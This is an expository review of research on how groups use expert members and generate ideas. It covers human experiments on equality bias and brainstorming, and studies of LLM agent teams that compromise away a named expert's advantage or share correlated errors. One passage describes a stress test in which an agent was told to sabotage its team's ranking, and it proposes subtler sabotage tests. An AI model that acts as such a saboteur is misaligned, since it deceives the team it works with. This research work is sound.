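Much of the evidence that groups can make good use of an expert member comes from a 2002 article by Bryan Bonner, Michael Baumann and Reeshad Dalal. Groups of three played Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden code from the feedback on each guess. Some groups learned how well each member had done alone. The groups gave extra weight to their best performer and did about as well as the best of three people playing separately.

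Pappu and colleagues cite this article when they write that human teams reliably match an expert whose identity they know, whereas agent teams don't. But Mastermind favours the expert, who can often use earlier feedback to prove that a guess is wrong. In the moon exercise, an expert mostly has to ask the others to trust them. The closest human evidence for that exercise comes from the groups that learned from an analogous case to look for their best member. They did slightly better than that member, but they had to find the person themselves. On a task where nobody can prove an answer right or wrong, people have failed to use an expert even when they could see who it was.

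### How unequal two people can be

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) measured how a gap in ability between two people affects what they gain by working together. Both partners watched two very brief displays, each with six striped patches arranged in a circle. One patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

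A person's sensitivity, s, describes how small a difference in contrast they can detect. Someone with twice the sensitivity does equally well with half the difference. The researchers assumed that partners tell each other how confident they are, and that confidence is the strength of what a person saw divided by how noisy that person's vision is. Every report then contains the same amount of random noise, whoever makes it, and adding two reports multiplies the noise by √2. The signal in the sum is proportional to s₁ + s₂. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

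s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

A weak observer adds as much noise as a strong one but less signal. The pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity. The researchers compared this model with three others. Here is what each predicts if the stronger partner's sensitivity is 1:

| What the pair does | Pair's sensitivity | Weaker partner at 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 1 |
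|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Always follows the better partner | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shares confidence | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| Shares what each saw and how reliable it is, separately | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.41 |

When the partner is 0.6 times as sensitive as the better member, sharing confidence makes the pair 13% more sensitive than the better member alone. When the partner is only 0.3 times as sensitive, sharing confidence makes the pair 8% less sensitive, so the better member should work alone. In the last row, a partner never makes the pair less sensitive than its better member, because the pair knows how far to discount a poor observer's report.

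The confidence model fit the results best. When partners had similar sensitivity, pairs did better than their better member. The researchers then secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials, which made the partners very unequal in sensitivity. The benefit disappeared, and most pairs in which the weaker partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity did worse than the stronger partner alone.

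Two further experiments tested the effects of talking and feedback separately. In one, pairs learned the right answer after every trial but could exchange only their choices, and they did no better than their better member. In the other, pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they did better than their better member. People therefore seem to learn something from a partner's confidence on a particular trial that they can't learn from the partner's past accuracy.

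Bahrami and colleagues suggest that some process loss may result naturally from a reasonable strategy. In their model, the pair falls short even though neither member is lazy or wants approval, because a confident report from a poor observer looks the same as one from a good observer. The data don't prove that people combine information this way, because the partners might instead have shared both what they saw and how reliable it was, and then used that information badly.

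### An equal say for unequal partners

In that experiment the noise moved between partners at random, so neither could learn whom to trust. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) gave the noise to the same person throughout, choosing whichever partner had been less sensitive in an earlier test. They also showed both partners after every trial who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member.

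Another 15 pairs had the same gap in ability but couldn't talk. They saw only each other's confidence ratings on a five-point scale, and did about as well as their better member. Partners with similar ability, by contrast, gained more from talking than from ratings. Conversation may carry more information than a rating but also make it harder to discount what a partner thinks. People may feel obliged to treat their partner as an equal, or may want to contribute even when they are doing badly.

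In 2015 Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues, including Bahrami, measured this tendency directly and called it equality bias. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes the experiment, in which 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs on 256 trials of a similar visual task. When partners disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both. The better partner was right in about 70% of the disagreements, so he should have given way about 30% of the time, but he did so more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner should have given way about 70% of the time but did so only about half the time.

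However, a better partner who gave way on a random 30% of trials would be right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for one who never gave way. Giving way helps only if the partners can tell when the weaker one is more likely to be right, for example by comparing how confident they are. Even so, the weaker partners' behaviour is hard to defend, because they overruled a better judge about half the time.

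Equality bias persisted when the researchers showed both men how well each was doing, when they secretly widened the gap in their performance, and when they paid them for correct decisions. It did not differ significantly between the three countries. Bahrami suggested that people may not want sole responsibility for a decision, and that the better member may not want to exclude the weaker one.

The bias isn't inevitable, though. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues (2016) again had pairs look for an odd item in a display. When one partner secretly had a noisier display, pairs who made private decisions before a joint one gave that partner's judgment too much weight. When pairs went straight to a joint decision, the more reliable partner dominated and performance improved. This complicates the advice to collect everyone's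 opinion before discussion. Doing so protects a group from cascades, but people who have already committed to an answer may feel it deserves a hearing.

Experiments on advice show a related pattern. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then revises their own. Someone who moves from 100 to 140 after seeing 200 has given the advice a weight of 40%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from about 17,300 people. The average weight was 32% for advisers described in ways that suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality, so even advisers who seemed good moved people less than halfway on average. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* similarly found that 46 participants trusted their own judgment more than that of an adviser who was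 better at the task.

Naming the expert doesn't reliably make people follow that person. It seemed to work in Mastermind, but the pairs in Mahmoodi's study saw each other's scores and still gave both members' opinions nearly equal weight. If agent teams fail to follow a named expert, they are not clearly different from human groups in this respect.

### When to average and when to defer

Equal weighting is sometimes the right policy. Suppose two people estimate a quantity, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, their average has a typical error of

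½ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

This is smaller than the better person's error as long as the other's error is less than √3, or about 1.7, times as large. The best possible weighting makes each person's weight proportional to 1/σ². If the better person's typical error is 10, the options compare as follows:

| Weaker person's typical error | Follow the better person | Plain average | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
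| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 15.8 | 9.5 |

Averaging judgments is the best strategy among people of equal ability, and it still helps when the gap in ability is moderate. When the gap is wide, following the better person is nearly as good as using the best weighting, and averaging is much worse. People who aren't sure of the right weights can therefore do well by averaging with people of similar ability and deferring to anyone far better.

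Larger groups can tolerate weaker members if the members' errors are independent. An expert whose estimates are typically off by 10 gains from averaging with three others as long as each of them is typically off by less than about 22. If the three always make the same error, as copies of one model might, the limit falls to about 13.

On a question with two options, a group can decide whether to follow its expert by comparing odds. An expert who is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for their answer. If three independent members who are each right 60% of the time all choose the other answer, their combined odds for it are about 3.4 to 1 (1.5³), so the group should follow the expert. If each of the three is right 70% of the time, their combined odds are about 12.7 to 1, and the group should overrule the expert.

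The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski argue for deference on more general grounds. They say that someone who recognizes a real authority should let that authority's judgment replace their own, rather than weigh it as one more piece of evidence. The calculations support this as a rule of thumb when the gap is wide and the others know nothing the expert doesn't, but not when the others have evidence of their own, as in a hidden profile.

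Deference also requires knowing who the expert is. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, everyone else is right 60% of the time, and ordinary discussion produces the right answer 75% of the time. Deferring to the person the group believes is the expert is better than discussion only if the group identifies the expert correctly more than half the time.

When nobody has a track record, confidence can help a group choose whose answer to use. In 2012 the psychologist Asher Koriat (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2012) paired people's answers without any discussion between them and took the more confident answer on each trial. The answers chosen this way were better than either person's own. But confidence reflects how many people would give an answer more closely than whether it is right, so the method backfires on questions that most people get wrong. According to *Making better decisions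 in groups*, a review of the research, members of small groups also tend to match one another's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability.

### Agent teams that know their expert

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Pappu and colleagues tested whether agent teams follow an expert. They used the free discussions described earlier, with four agents, four rounds and a majority vote at the end. The expert had only one of the four votes, so the team could match the expert only if other agents changed their minds.

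The researchers used three tasks from research on human groups. The first was the moon exercise. In the second, Lost at Sea, a yacht has caught fire and the team ranks 15 items, which the researchers compared with the US Coast Guard's ranking. The third was a hidden profile in which the team ranks four candidates for student body president. To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent the information behind the correct ranking. They told the team who the expert was in only some runs. Each team consisted of copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, copies of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each.

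These are the average errors, measured by adding up how far each item was from its correct rank:

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon exercise | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student body president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Pappu and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is how much a team improves when it learns who the expert is, and the leveraging gap is how far it still falls short of the expert after that. On the two survival tasks, the identification gap was close to zero, so nearly all the shortfall came from failing to use the expert. On the student president task, naming the expert closed a little under half of the shortfall. Averaged over the runs, teams with a named expert had 59% to 82% more error than the expert alone.

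The teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion alone doesn't explain why other teams did worse than their best member. However, the four experts had the same information, so they had little to disagree about. The comparison shows that discussion does no harm when every member knows the answer, and that the losses begin when members know different amounts.

In a variation, the researchers divided the expert information among the four agents and told the team who knew about which items. The baseline in this version was a single agent with all the information. The teams' error was 110% higher than the baseline on the moon exercise, 42% higher on Lost at Sea and 17% higher on the student president task, though this last difference was within its margin of error. No team member had all the information, so the result is about pooling knowledge and can't show that the teams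 gave an expert too little weight.

### How much the instructions matter

The researchers told the agents to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for clear reasons and avoid compromise. On the moon exercise, the researchers also used a program that repeatedly rewrites instructions and keeps the version that works best. In the version it produced, agents were told that the safest strategy was to copy the expert exactly. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

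Changing the wording of the instructions removed about two thirds of the gap, so wording matters a great deal, although Pappu and colleagues conclude that the problem is the discussion itself. Agents were originally told to propose refinements over four rounds, which may have led to many unnecessary changes. Pappu and colleagues are right, however, that the improved instructions leave discussion with no purpose, because a developer who knows which agent is the expert and only wants the others to copy it can save money by running the expert alone.

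### Compromise, team size and a saboteur

To see how teams lost the expert's advantage, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label what agents did in conversations where the team knew who the expert was. It labeled 30 conversations per task. Two people checked 50 of them and agreed with 94% of the labels. In one discussion of the moon exercise, an agent wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would land on the sunlit side and that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

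The researchers compared how often such behaviour occurred with how far the team fell short of the expert. A positive correlation means that more of the behaviour went with a larger shortfall:

| Behaviour | Moon exercise | Lost at Sea | Student body president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Others propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert gives ground | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
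| Expert holds firm | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |

None of the correlations for Lost at Sea was statistically significant, and neither was the one for experts who held firm on the moon exercise. The remaining correlations are consistent with compromise harming the team, but they don't show that it does. The labels apply only where agents disagreed with the expert. If the other agents start far from the expert's ranking, they have more to negotiate about and also further to move to reach that ranking, so compromise and error would rise together even if compromise did no harm.

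Larger teams fell further short. Across teams of two, four and eight agents, team size correlated with the shortfall at 0.32 to 0.59 on the three tasks, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. Equal weighting would produce roughly this pattern, since one expert has half the weight in a team of two but an eighth in a team of eight. Every added agent was a non-expert, so the result shows that adding non-experts dilutes one expert's influence, but it doesn't show what would happen if the new members brought knowledge of their own.

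The same tendency to compromise may also protect teams from a bad member. Pappu and colleagues suggest that it weakens a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. In another test, they gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly, while the other agents had only their ordinary knowledge. The team's error hardly rose on either survival task.

This test was easy, and it had only three runs per condition. The worst possible ranking of survival items puts the most useful ones last, and an agent with ordinary knowledge can see that this is absurd even if it has no habit of compromise. A harder test would have the saboteur make a few plausible changes, or name the saboteur as the expert. It would also help to put an expert and a saboteur in the same team. If the trade-off is real, instructions that make agents follow the expert more closely should also make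 them easier to mislead.

### What changes with the baseline

In the most widely quoted result, teams of four different models fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1% on five sets of test questions. The sets were general exam questions (MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard specialist questions (the text part of Humanity's Last Exam) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). Each team answered 100 questions from each set.

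Here the expert could change from one question to the next, so the baseline was the at-least-one-correct score. The official lay summary by Pappu and colleagues describes it as the accuracy a team could reach by "simply trusting whichever member was right". Comparing the teams with their best single model over the whole test gives a very different picture:

| Test | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Best single model | Team, expert named for each question | At least one correct |
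|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79% |

On four of the five tests, teams that had to find the expert themselves scored only 0.5 to 2 percentage points below their best model. With 100 questions, differences that small could easily be chance.

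The voting column suggests that these teams often did give the best model more weight. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 got 29% right alone and the other three models got 12.5% to 15%. A vote that counted all four equally got 14%, but after discussion the team got 28%, almost as high as GPT-5. If the agents had only averaged their opinions, the score should have stayed close to the vote's. Discussion also did better than voting on the other four tests, by 2 to 7 points. Voting usually did better in the debates between identical models described earlier, but those teams had no better member to give more weight to.

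MATH-500 is the exception, with a shortfall of 10.5 points. Its team consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all from 2024 or earlier. The ranking tasks, where teams also fell far short, used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. So the clear failures all come from older models, while teams that included newer ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, roughly matched their best member. The tasks differed too, so the age of the models may not be the reason. Running the ranking tasks with newer models would help settle this.

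Changing how the agents communicated removed most of the team's shortfall against its best member on MATH-500. Pappu and colleagues also tried a standard debate and a version of free discussion in which an agent could stay silent if it had nothing to add. When no expert was named, these methods scored 70% and 71%, compared with 63% for ordinary discussion. Both were within 3.5 points of the best model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the version that allowed silence scored 31%, slightly above GPT-5 alone. No method reached the at-least-one-correct score.

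Teams that were told which member was the expert on each question beat the best single model on four of the five tests, by 1.5 to 8 points. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify the expert. In the improved instructions for the short factual questions, the researchers even stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct, which no developer would know in practice.

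The runs in which teams knew the expert are a better test of deference. A team that always followed the named agent should have come close to the at-least-one-correct score. The teams fell short by 4% to 24%, with the largest gap on Humanity's Last Exam, so agents still overruled a correct expert fairly often. The article's conclusion gives 6.3% to 41.1% for these teams, but those figures belong to the teams that did not know the expert.

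The choice of baseline also affects the comparison with people. Human groups rarely reach the at-least-one-correct score either, and the course teams that nearly always beat their best student's total score never did. The agent teams roughly matched their best member on four out of five tests when judged by total score, the measure used for the course teams.

The contrast might be real on the ranking tasks, but Pappu and colleagues tested no human groups. In the moon exercise described earlier, human groups left to their own methods finished about two points behind their best member on average, while the agent teams finished about ten points behind. But the best human was only the most able of about four students, and the expert agent had NASA's own reasoning. The expert agent was therefore much further ahead of its teammates, so a team had more to lose by not following it. A fair comparison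 would give one person in each human group the same information, tell the others about it and see whether they copied that person's ranking. Mahmoodi's pairs behaved in a way that suggests the others might not copy it.

### Whether agreeable training is to blame

Pappu and colleagues suggest that agents compromise because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable, which may teach them to include every point of view instead of recognizing who knows more. They present this as an untested hypothesis. A direct test would compare a trained model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had this further training. If this training is the cause, teams of base models should defer to a named expert more often. However, base models follow instructions poorly, which would make the discussions hard to compare.

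There are other plausible causes. Even a base model might compromise, because it learns from human writing, in which people often look for a middle position. The people in the visual experiments had no such training and still gave poor partners too much weight. The discussion rules may also have contributed, since agents had to speak in every round even if they had nothing useful to say. Allowing silence raised the team's score by 8 points on MATH-500 and by 2 or 3 on two other tests, but made no difference on general exam questions and lowered the score by 3 points on short factual ones.

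Agents may also fail to tell a well-informed argument from one that only sounds reasonable. The agent that proposed eighth place for the heater had just agreed that the expert raised valid points. If it couldn't judge how strong those points were, compromising was understandable, and training it to be less agreeable would not improve its judgment. Anthropic's experiment with a lying scout gives some reason to think newer models are improving at this, since they relied less on averaging all reports and more on each source's record. But that experiment tested a single agent weighing scripted reports, with evidence that one source was wrong, whereas an agent with a named expert has to accept that its own view is probably mistaken.

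## Generating ideas with members who think alike

Following the expert makes sense when a question has one right answer and one member is most likely to know it. When a group needs a long list of ideas, or a few unusual ones, every member can add something, as long as they don't all think of the same things. People who brainstorm together usually come up with fewer ideas than they would separately. AI agents can avoid the main cause of that loss, but copies of one model start with much the same ideas.

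### Fewer ideas together than apart

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, popularized brainstorming in the 1950s. Members of a group suggest as many ideas as they can, the wilder the better. They build on one another's suggestions and hold back criticism. Osborn claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas this way as when working alone.

Psychologists tested the claim by comparing real groups with nominal groups, which fairly measure potential on an additive task like this one. In the first test, in 1958, nominal groups of four produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

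There were three main explanations. Only one person can speak at a time, so the others have to wait, which psychologists call production blocking. People may also keep ideas to themselves for fear of what others will think, or leave the work to the rest of the group. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments in Tübingen to find out which mattered most.

They began with free riding. Forty-eight schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some believed the experimenters would assess each person's ideas, and others believed that only the total for four people counted. These are the average numbers of different ideas per four people:

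| | Real groups | Nominal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assessment | 32 | 84 |
| Pooled assessment | 24 | 65 |

Individual assessment raised output, so some of the boys had probably been holding back. But even then, nominal groups produced more than two and a half times as many ideas as real groups, and more good ideas (13 compared with 3). The average idea was about equally original in both kinds of group.

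Fear of judgment also reduced output. In the second experiment, students brainstorming alone produced about 47 ideas per topic. Others, who believed that judges were listening or that psychology classes would watch a recording, produced about 26. To test whether this fear explains why real groups produce fewer ideas than nominal ones, Diehl and Stroebe then added the same threat to both. If people in real groups already fear one another's opinions, outside judges should affect them less. Output fell from 44 to 38 ideas in real groups and from 92 to 72 in nominal ones. The drop was smaller in real groups, as predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only two groups in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

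### Waiting for a turn

The fourth experiment tested blocking by making some people wait to speak even though everyone was in a separate room. The topic was how to reduce unemployment. Each person had a display with four lights, one for each group member, and a member's light came on when that member spoke. Some people could speak only when all the lights were off, while others could ignore them.

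| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing nobody | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Working alone without lights | 106 |

Waiting cut output by more than half, even when people could not hear one another. In that condition, other people's ideas couldn't distract them, and they had no reason to fear the group's reaction. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference between waiting and not waiting was large enough to be clear. The differences among the three conditions with waiting could have been due to chance.

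The ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session, so lack of time doesn't explain the result. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they don't develop new ones while they wait to speak. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, reports that later experiments supported an explanation of this kind by showing that blocking interferes with thinking.

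A 1991 meta-analysis confirmed that real groups do worse than nominal ones in both the number and quality of their ideas. The loss was larger in bigger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas aloud instead of writing them down. The meta-analysis concluded that social explanations, such as fear of judgment, fit this pattern better than blocking does. But the studies it compared differed in many ways at once. Although the experiment with the lights was small, it changed little except whether people had to wait, so it is better evidence about the cause.

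### Writing instead of talking

If waiting is the main problem, people should do better when they can all write at once. In electronic brainstorming, they type ideas into a shared program and can read what the others have typed. In an early experiment, typing raised output, and interacting groups that typed produced about as many ideas as nominal ones. The interacting groups also felt better about the process.

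Matching a nominal group is a modest success, because the members could have done as well without meeting. Stroebe and Diehl concluded in *Why Groups are less Effective than their Members* that even the best remedies for blocking had only brought people back to the level they would have reached alone.

Larger groups may be an exception. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Electronic Brainstorming: Illusions and Patterns of Productivity*, argued that electronic groups of nine or more clearly beat nominal groups, while small ones do not. *The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, a reply in the same journal, held that the evidence was too weak to establish this. It continued the argument of *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity*, which had doubted that the technology's gains outweigh its losses. An advantage for large groups would still make sense. People repeat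 one another more often in larger groups, and they can avoid this if they can see the list of ideas. Other people's ideas can also stimulate new ones once nobody has to wait their turn.

### Copies with the same first idea

Agents don't need to wait for one another, because a developer can have them all write at once. Even when they take turns, an agent doesn't have to hold on to an idea while another writes, since the model produces nothing between its turns. The evidence that agents loaf is thin, as described earlier. Some models hide disagreement from other agents and might similarly withhold ideas when brainstorming, but a developer can avoid this by collecting every agent's list before any agent reads another's.

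Agents can still produce few different ideas. The 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name were only picking a label, but Anthropic also saw agents make the same choices as one another when they had much more freedom. When researchers asked each agent in a team to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code into a working program. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

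These are striking examples that Anthropic picked out, so they don't measure how alike agents usually are. But they do show how a team can have little variety before its members have influenced one another at all. Suppose each member lists k ideas, drawn at random from M equally likely ones. On average, n members produce this many different ideas:

M · [1 − (1 − k/M)^n]

If people each list 20 ideas from a pool of 200, four people produce 69 different ideas and ten produce 130. If copies of a model each list 20 ideas from a pool of only 40, four copies produce about 38 different ideas and ten produce all 40.

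The copies in this example had lower potential performance to begin with, and they lost nothing by working together. A researcher who compared the team with a nominal group of the same copies would find no process loss, because the nominal group would also have about 38 ideas. To detect the lower potential, the researcher would have to compare the copies with people or with a more varied set of agents.

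### How many independent opinions a team is worth

Likeness also reduces the value of votes and estimates. The formula used earlier for three agents after a debate is a special case of a more general one. If r is the average correlation between members' errors, n members carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten members with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this from how much the number of right answers varies by chance. Suppose each member is right with probability s.

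1. One member's result has a variance of s(1 − s), so n independent members have a total variance of n·s(1 − s).
2. When errors are correlated, each member's result also varies together with the results of the n − 1 others. This adds n(n − 1)·r·s(1 − s).
3. The total is n·s(1 − s)·[1 + (n − 1)r], which is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent members.

Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent members whose share of right answers would vary as much. Here are some values:

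| Members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |

As the team grows, its worth approaches 1/r without exceeding it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes this point about panels of models that judge other models' work. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem earlier, for numerical estimates with correlated errors. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, they found that the upper limits on the precision of such estimates tend to be "remarkably low".

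The derivation assumes all members are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. Unequal correlations don't change the variance if the average stays the same, but they make some members more worth keeping than others. The formula describes only how much the vote count varies, so two teams with the same r can differ in how often their majority is right.

The correlation can also come from the difficulty of the questions. If some questions are hard for everyone, even strangers will tend to get the same ones wrong, and r will be above zero. So a low number of independent members isn't enough to show that models think alike. To show that, a researcher has to account for the difficulty of the questions or compare the models with people.

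### Different models, similar mistakes

Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model are worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. Ten more would add less than 0.1 of an independent rating.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using them in a team may not stop its members from thinking alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose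 the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Some of this agreement is expected, because question writers include wrong options meant to be tempting, and people choose those too. Models from the same company or with the same basic design also agreed more often. But so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. A developer who chooses the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than it seems.

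These percentages can't go into the formula as r, because they count only the questions that both models got wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as right. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

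Kohli also simulated judges who were each as accurate as the real ones but made their mistakes independently, after allowing for how much people had disagreed about each item. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel and 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

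By the same measure, simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing answers at random from the 100 people's pooled responses, which would hide any habits that particular people share. The same pooled responses also defined the right answers, which favours the people.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports an even lower figure, 1.6 independent evaluations from five models. That seems to overstate the problem, because the calculation is based on how much the number of votes varies between packages. The number would vary even if the models were independent, since some packages use cryptography and others don't.

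### Time is a river

The results so far are all about questions with a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. A program then turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Responses with nearly the same meaning scored close to 1. For 79% of the requests, the average similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

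In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores make the responses look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with responses to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1. But responses to the same request share a topic and a style, which raises their scores even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, so the effect is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested.

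Counting ideas is more informative than scoring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Among responses that gave only one metaphor, the share was 85%, so four of these picked at random would all be about rivers roughly half the time. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Across all the topics, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of classifiable responses.

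People might also choose the river very often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared people and language models on other creative tasks and found that the models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do.

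### Mixing models and assigning roles

Adding different models can restore some variety, but the company that made a model is a poor guide to how much variety it will add. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, fewer than the full panel was.

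A model's usefulness to a panel depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as the panel's average member, yet removing it raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Llama 4 Scout was slightly less accurate, but its mistakes were more unusual, and removing it made the panel worse. These differences are small and might not recur on other questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) offers a way to think about them by treating each model's errors as partly due to something all the models share and partly its own. The most accurate models may not form the best team if they share most of their errors.

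Weaker models can easily cost more than their variety is worth. Suppose three copies of a model always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time. A developer replaces two of them with weaker models whose errors are completely independent, and the three vote:

| Accuracy of each weaker model | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 75% | 86% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 67% | 80% |
| 60% | 74% |

The change helps only if the weaker models are right more than about two thirds of the time. In practice they usually need to be more accurate than that, because real models' errors are correlated. If the two weaker models always agreed with each other, they would outvote the better one whenever they differed from it, and the team would be only as accurate as they are.

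Giving a model a role costs less than adding another model. Schaeffer and colleagues told the 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The responses became much more varied on the measures that represent them as lists of numbers, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. This result is uncertain because the model that labelled the ideas failed to classify about twice as many responses as it had without the role. Every model received the same role, so a team whose members have different roles might do better, although assigned roles made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

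Giving agents different material may work better than giving them different personalities. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the team chose where to look, while the independent agents were assigned parts of the code. The independent agents found 21 flaws, nine of which the team's much larger search had missed. The forecasting system described earlier also gave each agent some evidence of its own. Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and many won't be copies of Claude.

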